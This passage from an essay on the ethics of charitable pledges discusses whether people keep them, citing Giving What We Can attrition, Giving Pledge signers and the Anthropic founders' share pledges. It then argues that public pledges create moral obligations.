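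However, the recipients knew that researchers would read their reports, and they had just received a large gift from strangers, which might make anyone feel generous. They also had to spend the money within three months, so they couldn't save it. Most of what they spent on others went to people such as family and friends rather than to charities. The result shows that many people share a windfall, but they might not do the same with a salary they had worked sixty hours a week to earn.

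### Do people keep their pledges?

A pledge could help someone who expects her generosity to fade, but the evidence on whether people keep such pledges is incomplete. Around 2015, Giving What We Can estimated that each year just under 2% of its members left and nearly 5% stopped responding. If everyone who stopped responding also stopped giving, only about half of a group of members would still be giving after ten years. But some of those who stopped responding may have kept giving without reporting it. Even perfect records wouldn't show how much difference the pledge made, because people who promise a tenth of their income are probably unusually generous to begin with.

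Very rich people can sign the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, reviewed the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010. Thirty-two were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. The institute counted only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, as having already given away half. It judged that eight of 22 deceased American signers had kept the pledge.

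The figures for signers who have died are more worrying, though researchers can't always trace private gifts or see what happens to an estate. Living signers haven't broken their promise, because they can still keep it in their wills. But a billionaire who waits until ninety to give may leave many people without help in the meantime, and a fortune that grows faster than its owner gives it away gets harder to dispose of.

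The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have each pledged 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropy. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) values their shares at about $99.3 billion at the latest private price, which put the pledges at about $79.4 billion. In its IPO filing, the company calls the pledges voluntary and revocable, and leaves open when the founders will give and to whom. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so the pledges may now be worth over $100 billion.

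Some employees give too. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that a programme for early employees matched their donations three to one, so someone who gave $1,000 directed $4,000 to charity. Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit, counting the founders' pledges and a new company fund (*From Carnegie to Claude*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

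It is too early to say whether the founders will keep their word. Even if they do, each would still have about $2.8 billion at the private price, some 280 times Robeyns's political limit. They could also keep much of their power, though a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Under the planned rules, the founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each could keep a say in how to cast them after giving away 98% of his or her shares. Their pledge therefore addresses the argument that surplus money could meet urgent needs much more than the argument that great wealth brings too much power.

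### Does a pledge create an obligation?

If Singer is right, rich people already owe most of their money to others, and a pledge only gives them another reason to give it away. If they were free to keep the money, any obligation to give it away must come from the pledge.

When you promise to help a friend move house, you owe the help to her. She may have turned down other offers because of your promise, and she can release you from it. A pledge to give to good causes doesn't identify anyone who could release you, so it may seem more like telling your colleagues that you plan to run a marathon, especially if you add to the pledge that you might change your mind.

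But people who announce a pledge usually expect others to treat it as more than a statement of their plans, and some do. A charity might hire nurses because it expects the money, and if the money never came, it would be worse off than if nobody had pledged anything. The donor may also have gained from the pledge, for instance if it made talented people keener to work for her. If she then keeps the money because she would rather have it, she is unfair both to the charity and to the people who came to work for her because of the pledge. Calling a pledge revocable warns people not to count on it too much and makes clear that no court will enforce it. But she can still have a moral duty to keep it, just as someone who promises to help a friend move house has a duty to help, even though no court would enforce that promise.

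A public pledge probably creates an obligation, which is stronger the more definite the pledge is and the more other people have reasonably relied on it. The obligation needn't hold in all circumstances. Someone who pledged a tenth of her income and then became too ill to work would have a good excuse for not giving it, while a founder whose shares had tripled in value would not.

A binding pledge would also affect Ana's choice between the guide dog and the surgery. McMahan would generally let her choose the lesser good because she hasn't yet parted with her money. Pummer notes that people who pledge haven't irrevocably given anything either, and can still decide to give nothing. But if Ana's pledge is morally binding, she is no longer free to keep the $40,000, and training the guide dog would use up money that could have paid for 2,000 people's operations.
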